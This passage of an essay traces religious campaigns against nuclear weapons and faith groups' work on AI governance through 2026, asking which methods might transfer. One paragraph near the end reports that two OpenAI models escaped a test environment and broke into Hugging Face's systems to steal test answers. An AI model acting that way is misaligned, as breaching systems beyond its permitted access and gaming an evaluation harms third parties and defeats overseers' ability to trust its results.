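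In 1983 the Catholic bishops wanted every new weapon to be judged by whether it made disarmament more likely. In 2010, according to the Catholic magazine America, Hubbard reassured senators by citing experts who argued that the new spending would keep the deterrent "safe and reliable". He was trying to win a vote, and the government would have had to replace much of its ageing equipment anyway. But the treaty has since expired, and the modernisation programmes it helped to secure continue.

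### Breaking into weapons plants

A few Catholic radicals took direct action rather than bargain with the Senate. *Peace Movements and Religion in the U.S.* (2019) traces their tradition to Dorothy Day's Catholic Worker movement. Day believed that the Gospel called for nonviolent resistance to every injustice, a position that made her unpopular after Pearl Harbor. On 9 September 1980, the priest Daniel Berrigan, his brother Philip and six others entered a General Electric plant in King of Prussia, Pennsylvania, where they hammered on the nose cones of nuclear warheads and poured blood on documents. They called this action Plowshares, after the same prophecy that inspired the East German badge.

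Activists have carried out about a hundred similar actions since then, in several countries. They usually wait for the police because they want to explain themselves in court. American judges have rarely let them argue that they broke a small law to prevent a great crime. Sentences have varied widely. The King of Prussia group received terms of up to ten years, but after a decade of appeals a court resentenced them to time served. Some of the protesters who damaged a missile silo in Missouri in 1984 received 18 years.

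In July 2012 Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, and two other Catholic activists cut through four fences at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They reached the building that holds much of the country's weapons-grade uranium, splashed it with blood, painted slogans and chipped at the wall with a hammer. Guards had ignored alarms, and some cameras did not work. The Energy Department's inspector general reported "troubling displays of ineptitude". The plant stopped its nuclear operations for about two weeks, and the security contractor lost its contract. A jury convicted all three activists of sabotage. In 2015 an appeals court overturned that conviction because they had not meant to interfere with the country's defence, and they left prison after two years.

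The best-documented result of a Plowshares action is tighter security around nuclear weapons. That benefited the public, since terrorists could have used the same route, but it was not what Rice wanted. Seven more Catholics broke into the Kings Bay submarine base in Georgia in 2018 and received sentences of up to 33 months. None of these actions is known to have delayed a weapon for long. They have kept a small community together for over forty years, but few people will risk prison, and many Christians who oppose nuclear weapons also oppose trespass and property damage.

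### A treaty without the nuclear powers

Other campaigners looked for a way to act without American and Russian agreement. The NPT's review conferences work by consensus, so one country can block any decision, whereas in the UN General Assembly each country has one vote and none has a veto. In the 1990s a group of governments, the Red Cross and private organisations had negotiated a ban on landmines without the largest military powers. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition founded in 2007, hoped to ban nuclear weapons the same way.

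The plan had three parts. Campaigners would talk about burned and irradiated people rather than deterrence theory, on which officials of nuclear-armed states were the recognised experts. They would work with countries that had no nuclear weapons but would suffer from fallout, or from crop failures if smoke from burning cities cooled the climate. And they would seek a treaty making the weapons illegal even if nuclear-armed states did not sign it, hoping that banks, allies and voters would come to regard possession as shameful. ICAN's *The Netherlands and the UN Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2019) described nuclear weapons as the only weapons of mass destruction without an explicit global ban.

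Governments held three conferences on the effects of nuclear weapons, in Oslo in 2013 and in Mexico and Vienna in 2014. At Oslo, relief agencies told them that nobody could adequately help the victims of a nuclear explosion. The focus on the weapons' effects suited religious bodies, as the campaign against fallout had in the 1950s, because they could speak about suffering without first settling whether deterrence was moral.

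The World Council of Churches had called for the prohibition of nuclear weapons as early as 1954, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes. It now asked its member churches, many of them in Africa, Latin America and the Pacific, to lobby their governments for a ban. Soka Gakkai International, the Buddhist movement that had campaigned for abolition since 1957, produced a travelling exhibition with ICAN and worked with the World Council on joint statements to diplomats at successive meetings. PAX, the successor to the Dutch church campaign against cruise missiles, helped lead ICAN.

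Unlike the others, the Holy See had a seat among the governments. It is normally only an observer at the UN, but it could vote at the treaty conference. On 7 July 2017, 122 countries adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Holy See ratified it on 20 September, the day it opened for signature. ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize that year.

The treaty would probably exist even without the religious groups. Austria, Mexico, South Africa and a few other governments did most of the diplomatic work, and the Red Cross and the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were at least as persuasive as any church. Religious groups were useful mainly in the long stretches when little was happening and most governments and donors had lost interest. Soka Gakkai International and the World Council kept staff working on disarmament through those years.

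### How the Netherlands came to vote no

Dutch campaigners sought a national ban on nuclear weapons in a country with American nuclear bombs on its soil. PAX, the Dutch Red Cross and the ethical bank ASN collected more than 45,000 signatures, above the 40,000 needed to oblige parliament to debate the proposal. PAX (2016) argued in the proposal that 115 countries already had such a ban, and that the Netherlands could act as a "bridge builder" within NATO.

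Parliament debated the proposal on 28 April 2016. Parliament did not ban nuclear weapons from the country, but a large majority wanted the government to work for an international ban. According to PAX's account of the debate, the foreign minister, Bert Koenders, agreed to do so at a UN meeting the following week. PAX also reported that parliament adopted a motion on 17 May asking the government to work actively for treaty negotiations.

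That October the UN voted on whether to start the negotiations. The United States asked all its NATO allies to vote no, while the Dutch parliament wanted the government to vote yes. The Netherlands was the only NATO country to abstain, according to DutchNews.nl (2016). NL Times' *Netherlands didn't vote on UN talks over international nuclear weapons ban* (2016) gives the result as 123 countries in favour, 38 against and 16 abstaining. Koenders said he sincerely supported a ban but could not see how anyone would check compliance. Jan Gruiters, the head of PAX, complained that the government had once again ignored parliament's express wish.

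The Dutch government attended the talks in 2017. PAX reported that the Netherlands was the only NATO member among the 132 countries at the first round. The government said from the start that it could sign only a treaty compatible with its obligations to the alliance. The other delegations wanted to ban hosting another country's nuclear weapons and assisting nuclear threats. The ban on assistance also kept Japan out. Both bans were central to the treaty, so the delegations could not have satisfied the Dutch without giving up much of its purpose. In July the Netherlands cast the only vote against the treaty, and Singapore abstained.

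PAX had therefore got the Dutch government to attend the conference, which no other campaign in a NATO country managed, but it could not change what the government did there. Dutch parliamentary motions are not legally binding, and in 2017 no party was ready to bring down the government over the ban treaty, as a few Christian Democrats had been ready to do over cruise missiles in 1979. In a later survey, most Dutch people wanted to join the treaty only if nuclear-armed states or other NATO allies did too.

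The effects continued for a little while after the vote, and at parliament's request the Netherlands sent observers to the treaty's first meeting in 2022. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, the Dutch government told ICAN in October 2023 that it could not join the treaty "in its current form" because NATO was a nuclear alliance in which the Netherlands had "a nuclear weapons task".

### Banks and pension funds

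PAX also campaigned against the financing of nuclear weapons. With ICAN it published *Don't Bank on the Bomb*, a regular list of the companies that make nuclear weapons and the banks, insurers and pension funds that finance them. Savers could then complain to their own bank, which is easier than lobbying a foreign ministry. In January 2018, six months after the treaty was adopted, the Dutch public employees' pension fund ABP, one of the largest in the world, announced that it would sell its shares in makers of nuclear weapons. It cited changes in society at home and internationally.

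ABP's decision is fairly good evidence that the treaty and the campaign influenced an institution outside government, but much weaker evidence that they affected weapons. When a fund sells shares, another investor buys them, and the company loses nothing directly. The company might have to pay more to borrow if enough lenders refused, but by PAX's own count several hundred institutions were still financing the industry. The main customers are also governments, which can pay higher prices if they have to. And the companies that build American, British and French weapons are easier to shame than the state firms that build missiles for Russia and China, over which Dutch savers have no influence.

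### Pope Francis condemns possession

On 10 November 2017 Pope Francis told a conference at the Vatican that the threat to use nuclear weapons, "as well as their very possession, is to be firmly condemned". He mentioned the risk that a weapon might go off by accident. John Paul II had accepted deterrence only as a temporary step. A Vatican paper for the 2014 Vienna conference had argued that the nuclear powers were treating it as permanent, and Francis's condemnation followed from that argument. In Hiroshima in 2019 he called possession immoral.

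This settled a question the American bishops had left open in 1983, but it raised two more. If having the weapons is wrong, must a government give them up at once, even if its enemies keep theirs? And may a Catholic serve on a submarine that carries them? Francis gave no instructions on either, and the Vatican continued to call for negotiated disarmament by all sides. A sympathetic official could therefore agree with the Pope and go on doing the same job, much as officials had under the bishops' conditions.

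Probably few Catholics changed their minds. The Berkley Center's *Unlocking the Catholic Potential for Nuclear Disarmament* observes that many American Catholics depart from church teaching on many issues, knowingly or not, and that prominent Catholics openly resisted Francis on several, including the death penalty. The bishops' 1983 letter received far more publicity but had faded from memory within a few years.

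John Wester, the archbishop of Santa Fe, is among those who did take it up. His archdiocese is home to the Los Alamos and Sandia weapons laboratories, whose employees attend its churches, and to people who fell ill after nuclear tests. In August 2023 Santa Fe and Seattle, where Archbishop Hunthausen had once protested against Trident, formed a partnership with the dioceses of Hiroshima and Nagasaki to work for abolition. Wester told Letman that he wants priests to educate their parishioners and talk to elected officials. This is far less than Bishop Matthiesen asked of the Pantex workers in 1981, and people are more likely to do it, but it has not yet led to any change in policy.

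### Does the ban treaty change anything?

Supporters of the treaty argue that it works slowly, by changing what governments can decently say and do. They point to the landmine ban, which led some countries outside it to use fewer mines. In June 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine and hinted at nuclear use, the treaty's members condemned all nuclear threats, "explicit or implicit". That November the leaders of the G20, including those of several nuclear powers, declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". ICAN sees a connection between the two statements. It may be right, but China and India had their own reasons to warn Russia, and diplomats needed a phrase that everyone at the summit could accept.

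Sceptics point out that the treaty's members had no nuclear weapons when they joined, and nearly all had already promised under the NPT not to get any. The countries that own the weapons have said they will never join and are building new ones. Letman reports that spending on nuclear arms rose by nearly 20 percent in 2025. Campaigns to shame governments also work unevenly. One can embarrass a Dutch minister in front of voters, but nobody in North Korea can run one. If the stigma weakened only democracies, it could leave their citizens less safe, as NATO's defenders argued about the protests of the 1980s.

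Recent events support the sceptics. Germany and Norway sent observers to the treaty's meetings in 2022 and 2023 but stayed away in 2025. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian invasion. If countries abandon such a popular norm when they feel threatened, a norm against nuclear weapons is unlikely to be stronger.

However, the common objection that the ban would undermine the NPT, raised by the Dutch and other governments, has turned out to be weak. The NPT is in serious trouble, but its conferences have failed for other reasons: a dispute about a weapons-free zone in the Middle East in 2015, Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station in 2022, and Iran in 2026.

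The treaty has so far had some influence on language and investment and has given campaigners a permanent place to meet. It has not removed a weapon from any country. Its supporters say the effect may take decades, which is possible, but nobody can test that today.

### A German second thought

The war in Ukraine also divided churches that had once agreed. In 2007 the Evangelical Church in Germany declared that threatening to use nuclear weapons could no longer count as legitimate self-defence. In a new memorandum on peace in November 2025, it still held that nuclear weapons could not be justified ethically and that the world should outlaw them. But it accepted that possessing them might be politically necessary while hostile states had them, because giving them up unilaterally could expose people to blackmail or attack.

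Pacifists in the church objected that this gave governments permission to carry on. It comes close to the Heidelberg compromise of 1959, but the church now openly describes a dilemma in which every choice involves guilt. That may be more honest than condemning the weapons while living under their protection. It also leaves the church with little to ask of a German government, which in any case has no nuclear weapons of its own and only hosts American ones. The Vatican and the largest Protestant body in Germany now disagree on whether possession can be tolerated, so politicians can cite whichever church supports their view.

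### Nuclear arms control in 2026

New START's expiry in February ended more than fifty years of treaties between Washington and Moscow on the size of their arsenals. In late April diplomats gathered in New York for the NPT's review conference. After four weeks of talks, its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced on 22 May that he would not put the eight-page draft to a decision. He called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime". According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), an important reason for the failure was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence, while Iran rejected it and wanted the document to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

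More than 100 faith organisations signed a joint statement around the time of the conference, complaining that the nuclear powers had "deferred, diluted, and in many cases openly dismissed" their duty to negotiate disarmament. Nothing in the record of the conference suggests that the statement affected the dispute over Iran. Anna Ikeda, who represents Soka Gakkai International at the UN, told Letman that disarmament groups need to reach people outside their own circle, and recalled the million people who marched in New York in 1982. No religious body has organised anything close to that size since.

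Pope Leo XIV has kept to Francis's position on nuclear weapons. The gist of his foreword to a collection of his addresses is that "it is not atomic weapons that generate peace, but disarmament", as The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV urges nuclear disarmament in new book* reported in July. That spring President Trump falsely accused him of supporting a nuclear-armed Iran, the kind of attack that earlier religious critics of the bomb also faced. In October a Vatican diplomat called total elimination the "only lasting response" to the nuclear danger, according to Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat calls for total elimination of nuclear weapons*.

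The ban treaty's members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December. It went far more smoothly than the NPT meeting, which is unsurprising given that no nuclear powers were members. According to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026), they adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus and agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. Although the mechanism is voluntary, it could bring some practical help to people in places such as Kazakhstan and the Pacific islands, where other countries tested their bombs, and it does not depend on the nuclear powers joining.

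ICAN's director counted 1,000 non-governmental participants and more than 80 side events at the treaty's review conference (Parke, *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review*, 2026). Seventy religious groups, over two dozen of them Catholic, issued an appeal called "Choose Life" (Catholic Culture, *Catholic organizations, religious orders sign interfaith appeal against nuclear weapons*). The Holy See's delegation told the conference that the treaty's significance "cannot be overstated" (Catholic Culture, *Vatican diplomat hails importance of Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*). The delegation also warned about automated weapons and cited Pope Leo's encyclical on artificial intelligence (Catholic World Report, *Holy See warns UN nuclear ban conference of rising ‘culture of power’*, 2026).

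## Faith communities and advanced AI, 2020–2026

The Vatican had already been working on artificial intelligence for more than six years when the Holy See's delegation warned the ban treaty's members about automated weapons. Other religious bodies had joined it, mostly since 2023. They have published teaching, held meetings, campaigned for laws and advised AI companies. No government is known to have changed its AI policy because of them, though some of their efforts have reached people who decide how companies build AI.

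### The Rome Call

In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics institute, signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government. The signatories committed to six principles: transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. The text predated ChatGPT by more than two years and was mostly about problems such as biased algorithms and decisions that nobody could explain.

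The companies gave up very little by signing. The Rome Call has no inspectors, deadlines or penalties, and Microsoft and IBM had already published similar principles. Neither is known to have held back a product because of the Call. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which now make the strongest models, were not among the original signatories.

The Rome Call did better at bringing religions together. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed it in January 2023. In July 2024 the academy took it to Hiroshima, where leaders from eleven religions met and many signed. One of the hosts was Religions for Peace Japan, a branch of the organisation that grew out of the 1970 Kyoto conference. Meeting in Hiroshima linked AI to nuclear weapons, but the new signatories were clergy rather than AI developers.

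In July 2026 an assembly of Nobel laureates made the same connection in a Rome Declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. Governments had acted first on the most urgent question, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

### What "disarming" AI means

The Vatican's first long teaching document on AI was *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two of its departments published in January 2025, under Pope Francis. It argues that AI is a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it. The note covers schools, medicine, work and war, and calls for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. It uses the phrase "existential risk" for these weapons. It also notes that some people hope for superintelligence, AI that would far surpass human abilities, while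 others fear it, but does not judge how likely it is.

Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis in May 2025, gave the subject much more authority by devoting his first encyclical to it. He published *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity") on 25 May 2026. The Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (2026) describes it as the first encyclical by an American and the first to deal extensively with AI. Like John XXIII's 1963 encyclical, it addresses everyone, not only Catholics.

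The encyclical demands that AI be "disarmed". In *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, given at the launch, Leo XIV (2026) said he had chosen a strong word to attract attention. Disarming AI means freeing it from "logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". Leo was troubled by weapons that hardly anyone can control, and also by algorithms that use biased data to deny people healthcare or jobs.

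Pope Leo compared disarming AI with the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament, but he does not want to abolish AI. In the same speech he compared AI with nuclear energy, which he wants to serve everyone, and told his audience not to fear it. He added that disarming was not enough and people also had to build. A government could therefore disarm AI in Leo's sense and continue to develop it.

The encyclical's demands on states are clearest about war. The American bishops' guide, USCCB's *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare*, summarises three of them. A person must always be accountable for the use of force, through a clear chain of responsibility. No automated process may take the decision to kill. Countries must agree on a framework that curbs the arms race and protects civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes the encyclical's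 requirement that human control be "effective, self-aware and responsible". An officer who approves a computer's list of targets without time to check it would presumably not meet that requirement.

Leo asks companies to work for the common good rather than profit, and wants governments to regulate them robustly. He writes that technology "is never neutral" because it takes on the characteristics of the people who design, finance, regulate and use it. A developer therefore cannot put all the blame for harm on its customers. The encyclical contrasts the Tower of Babel, a proud technical project, with the rebuilding of Jerusalem's walls, in which each family did its part. Leo prefers the second approach, even if it is slower. The Arms Control Association notes that he also rejects the idea, which it associates with Elon Musk, that humans are merely a "biological boot loader" for a greater intelligence.

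Some of these demands are easier to check than others. A state either allows machines to choose human targets or it does not, though proving it may be difficult. But inspectors cannot measure "logics of domination" the way they count missiles, and nearly every AI company already claims to meet the demand that AI serve humanity. The American bishops' conditions for accepting nuclear deterrence were also hard to check.

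Shortly before the encyclical appeared, the Vatican set up a commission on AI with members from seven of its departments, according to The Next Web's *Pope Leo XIV calls AI-directed warfare a “spiral of annihilation”*. This gives the Church a permanent body to follow the subject after publicity for the encyclical dies down. It is still unknown whether *Magnifica Humanitas* has changed what Catholics think, and the precedent of the American bishops' 1983 letter, which soon faded from memory, is not encouraging.

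### The appeal to Geneva

On 30 October 2026 Leo addressed AI researchers and other experts at the Vatican. The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, co-sponsored the meeting with the Pontifical Academy for Life, according to the Associated Press article *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026).

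Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, said that the future of AI depends on human choices, including the choice to refuse some uses of it. He thought a reliable system that serves people was worth more than an extremely powerful one whose consequences nobody can foresee or control. Of his points, this one applies most directly to the companies racing to build the strongest models. Leo also opposed giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, because an injured person might then face "a faceless entity" instead of someone who could be held responsible. He asked for the benefits of AI to reach those most in need.

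He told the experts that many of the right principles were already known but that the world lacked effective institutions to apply them, which he called perhaps the most urgent problem. He wanted shared standards, independent oversight and remedies for people whom AI had harmed. His criticism also applied to the Vatican's own Rome Call, which had set out principles without any way to enforce them.

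Pope Leo made his most specific request to the governments about to meet in Geneva under a UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. He asked them to take "concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons" (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*). The head of the UN and the president of the Red Cross had made a similar joint appeal in August, repeating one from three years earlier. Religious groups had been working on the issue for longer. The Dutch group PAX helped found the coalition Stop Killer Robots in 2013, and Soka Gakkai International later joined it.

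Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on Monday, 16 November, and the conference ended the following Saturday without agreement to negotiate a treaty. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Since the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, these objections were enough to prevent agreement. The members instructed a group of experts to spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and postponed deciding whether it would be legally binding.

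JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that, by Stop Killer Robots' count, 98 states supported a binding agreement or were open to one. The seven countries leading the effort included Austria and Mexico, which had also helped lead the effort for the nuclear ban treaty. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the result, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called it "an empty agreement".

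Leo's appeal does not seem to have changed the result. Many of the governments that wanted a treaty had wanted one for years, and two powers with large military programmes blocked it with their objections. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and that negotiators must respect states' defence interests. An appeal to conscience does not answer that argument, because the disagreement is partly about whether new law is needed. At most, the Pope gave sympathetic diplomats another reason to persist.

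### Calls to stop superintelligence

A ban on autonomous weapons would leave companies free to build superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI, signed the statement. His signature did not commit the Church, and Pope Leo's speeches in May and October 2026 called for control over AI but not for such a prohibition.

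A few months earlier, in May 2025, two American evangelical leaders with ties to President Trump, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, had taken a similar position in an open letter to him. They wanted the United States to develop AI quickly for purposes such as curing disease, but not to build autonomous machines smarter than humans that nobody knows how to control. Conservatives could support this demand, like the nuclear freeze, without appearing weak towards a foreign rival. There is no evidence that the letter changed Trump's policy.

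The larger American churches have mostly asked for less. The Southern Baptist Convention, the country's largest Protestant denomination, passed a resolution on AI in June 2023 stressing human dignity and calling for careful use of the technology. In June 2025 several committee chairmen of the Catholic bishops' conference sent Congress a list of ethical principles for AI policy. Such statements are general enough that members can agree with them whatever they think of superintelligence, but this also lets a senator agree with them and still vote either way on almost any bill.

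Specialised groups have also appeared, including Faith Leaders for Secure AI. Another, AI and Faith, is a Seattle-based network that connects religious thinkers with people who work in technology. It has a joint curriculum project with the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank. If the curriculum reaches ordinary congregations, it will give them something the American bishops never gave their parishes in 1983.

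A good deal of this activity depends on one secular donor. The Future of Life Institute organised the superintelligence statement, sponsored the October meeting at the Vatican and has offered grants for religious projects on advanced AI. The largest gift it has received came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The institute's money lets small religious groups hire staff and hold events, but it also lets opponents portray them as a front for people who already feared AI. That charge is weak against the Vatican, which was asking for limits on autonomous weapons years before the 2026 meeting, but it would be harder to answer for a new group that had taken no interest in AI before the grants arrived.

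### Believers who are less afraid

On 28 September 2026, flying home from France, Leo told reporters that he was not in "panic mode" about AI and slept at night, but that "we can't just sit back and pretend nothing is going to happen" (The News International, *Pope Leo doubles down on AI warnings after return from France*, 2026). *Pope Leo XIV says he’s not losing sleep over AI apocalypse fears* (Mares, 2026) reports that he wanted people to take the experts' concerns seriously. He also said he did not consider such concerns "fake news", which Euronews' *Pope Leo XIV calls for additional international AI safety guardrails* (2026) treated as a contradiction of President Trump.

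Leo is therefore a more cautious ally than some campaigners might want. He has not predicted that AI will escape human control, and much of his writing about it concerns work, war and inequality. In November 2025 he told a meeting of Catholic AI developers that technological innovation can be a way to take part in God's act of creation.

Some Christians in the technology industry are much more enthusiastic. Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, is now a senior executive at Gloo, which sells AI tools and other technology to churches. He has described his life's mission as working on technology that would improve everyone's life and hasten the return of Christ. On this view, building AI well is a form of Christian service, and believers who stay out of the industry let others decide its values.

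Peter Thiel, an investor and a Christian, has made a religious argument against the campaigners. In private lectures in San Francisco in 2025, he warned that the Antichrist might come to power by promising peace and safety from catastrophes, including one caused by AI. He argued that people frightened enough of the technology might accept a world government that could never be removed. He said some prominent critics of AI were helping to prepare the way for the Antichrist.

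Thiel's argument raises a serious worry even without the Antichrist. A body strong enough to stop every dangerous AI project would need wide powers of surveillance, and a bad government could abuse them. The same objection applies to the international institutions Leo wants. But the nuclear treaties gave inspectors access to missile bases without creating a world government, so strict limits do not have to end in tyranny. Thiel has large investments in AI and weapons companies, which would lose money if the campaigners succeeded.

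### Advising the companies

The speakers at the launch of *Magnifica Humanitas*, in which Pope Leo criticised the AI industry, included Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Leo thanked him by name and accepted his invitation "to walk together, to listen and to speak".

Anthropic had already been seeking religious advice. Catholic clergy were among the outsiders who commented on the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes the values it wants Claude to hold and how it wants Claude to behave. One was Brendan McGuire, a priest in Silicon Valley who used to work in the technology industry. In March the company invited about fifteen Christian leaders to its San Francisco headquarters for two days of talks. They discussed how Claude should respond to people who are grieving or thinking of harming themselves, as well as Claude's own moral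 status.

In spring 2026 representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic also met religious leaders in New York at a roundtable on a "Faith-AI Covenant". The organiser, the Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, hoped it would produce norms that companies could adopt. Hindus, Sikhs, Baha'is and several Christian churches took part, a broader group than Anthropic's guests in March, who gave advice from only one of the religions that Claude's users follow.

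These consultations put religious thinkers in direct contact with people who can change a product, which the Pope's appeal to Geneva did not. A priest who has sat with the dying may well know more than an engineer about what to say to a widow. Anthropic uses its constitution in training, so one good suggestion could affect conversations with millions of people.

But the companies have most of the power in these meetings, and none of the religious advisers has the authority to delay a model's release. Anthropic paid for the March meeting and chose its guests, and it can ignore their advice while benefiting from the association with them. Advisers who value their access may hesitate to criticise the company in public. It is not clear which passages of the constitution, if any, Anthropic changed because of the clergy who read it. The subjects known to have been discussed mostly concern how a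 model should behave, and a company can accept good advice on comforting the bereaved without slowing its work on more powerful systems.

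## Which methods would carry over to advanced AI

Religious bodies have so far responded to AI mostly with statements, meetings and advice to companies. They tried many more methods against nuclear weapons, and a few worked under particular conditions. Those few would work for AI only if it meets the same conditions, and in several respects AI is harder to control than the bomb was.

### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

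*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) looks for lessons in the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of June 1946 to put the dangerous parts of nuclear technology under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it, and the talks had failed by the end of the year. Zaidi and Dafoe found that a shock such as Hiroshima can make radical ideas respectable, even among hard-headed officials, but that much of the support is cynical and soon fades. They also warned that the bomb is a poor analogy for AI in several ways.

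Governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, but private companies lead AI development, so a church that persuades a president has not necessarily persuaded anyone who trains a model. Still, governments can intervene quickly. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that American export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks in the summer of 2026, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of a model.

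AI is also useful to ordinary people, for example in helping children with homework. Strict limits on it might therefore noticeably affect churchgoers' daily lives, whereas a nuclear freeze in the 1980s would not have.

The American Catholic bishops spent two and a half years writing a single letter, whereas AI changes within months. As one OpenAI employee has pointed out, AI went in four years from first understanding language to superhuman feats of software engineering.

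Rules for AI would be hard to verify because software is easy to copy and hide, whereas satellites could photograph missile silos. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, and found this problem throughout. Some researchers think inspectors could track the specialised chips that AI needs, much as they track uranium. But chips give off no radiation to detect, and controls on chips may not stop a trained model from spreading once its developer has released it.

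Finally, AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that accidents with AI could seem "fantastic", but they seem less so now. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said OpenAI had paused its own model training. The incident alarmed people in the industry, but it killed nobody and gave the public nothing to fear in daily life. The fallout that reached the *Lucky Dragon* in 1954 killed a crew member and made people afraid of their food, and a mass movement followed.

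Hatz argues that comparing the two technologies is useful despite these differences, because we can learn even from nuclear policies that would fail for AI. This applies to campaigners' methods as well as to treaties.

### Refusing a site

Mormon leaders helped keep the MX missile's shelters out of Utah in 1981, when most residents already opposed them and the government could put the missile somewhere else. AI meets both conditions. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings that house AI chips, and favoured limits in 40 of them (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Only voters in Harwood, North Dakota, went the other way, rejecting a review requirement. Elsewhere, voters approved five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. In Grove City, Ohio, developers now need voters' approval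 for any project that covers over 50 acres or draws very large amounts of power or water.

The total somewhat overstates the votes' strength, since nine of the 40 were on non-binding questions. A local vote may also come too late. Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted by about two to one in April to restrict future data centres, but the city already had a large project that President Trump supported (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*).

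The voters' reasons resembled those of Utah's ranchers. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility bills and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organisers had campaigned on these issues for years. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds concerns about local control and how fast companies are building. A church could join such a campaign without taking a view on superintelligence, as the Mormon leaders joined theirs without rejecting the missile. How much a church would add is uncertain. Quin Monson, a political scientist at the Mormon church's university, told The Salt Lake Tribune that the effect of a statement by its leaders depends a great deal on how they frame and communicate it.

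The method also has the same weakness as in 1981, because it can block a site without stopping the project. Reagan gave up the shelters but kept the missile, and a company that one town refuses can build in another town or country. Zoning rules also treat a data centre that trains dangerous models the same as one that stores photographs. Local refusals could slow the whole industry only if they spread until land and power became scarce. That is possible, because Americans had held only six such votes before November and opponents of data centres had won them all. But most of these voters want cheaper electricity, and a company that builds its own power station and pays the town well might win many of them over.

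### Writing a teaching document in public

The American bishops influenced the nuclear debate in 1983 because they questioned officials and experts at length, published their drafts, and got replies from a government that had too much to lose by ignoring them. AI experts are just as willing to talk. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) reports that about 200 people, including 30 Nobel laureates and around 20 leading AI researchers, attended the Vatican-hosted meeting that issued the Rome Declaration in July 2026. At the meeting, the physicist Brian Schmidt said that he might reach a million people, but the Pope could reach two billion.

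AI companies have less reason to answer a bishop's questions than the Reagan administration did. Defence officials already had to justify American strategy to Congress, while a company can refuse questions by citing trade secrets. But AI companies want to look responsible, so a bishop could put pressure on them by publicly naming those that declined to testify.

Speed is the greater difficulty, because a letter that took thirty months to write would describe models that were no longer in use. The bishops distinguished between principles and their applications, and a church could use that distinction to work faster. It could settle its principles once, for instance that a person must answer for every decision to kill, and publish judgments on particular systems each year. The Vatican's new commission on AI could do this work, though it would need technical staff. Even a well-informed document,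 however, may change few churchgoers' minds.

### What *Laudato Si'* did to Catholic opinion

In June 2015 Pope Francis published *Laudato Si'*, an encyclical on the environment that called for action on climate change. Researchers knew it was coming and surveyed people beforehand, so it is a better test of religious leaders' influence than the bishops' 1983 letter.

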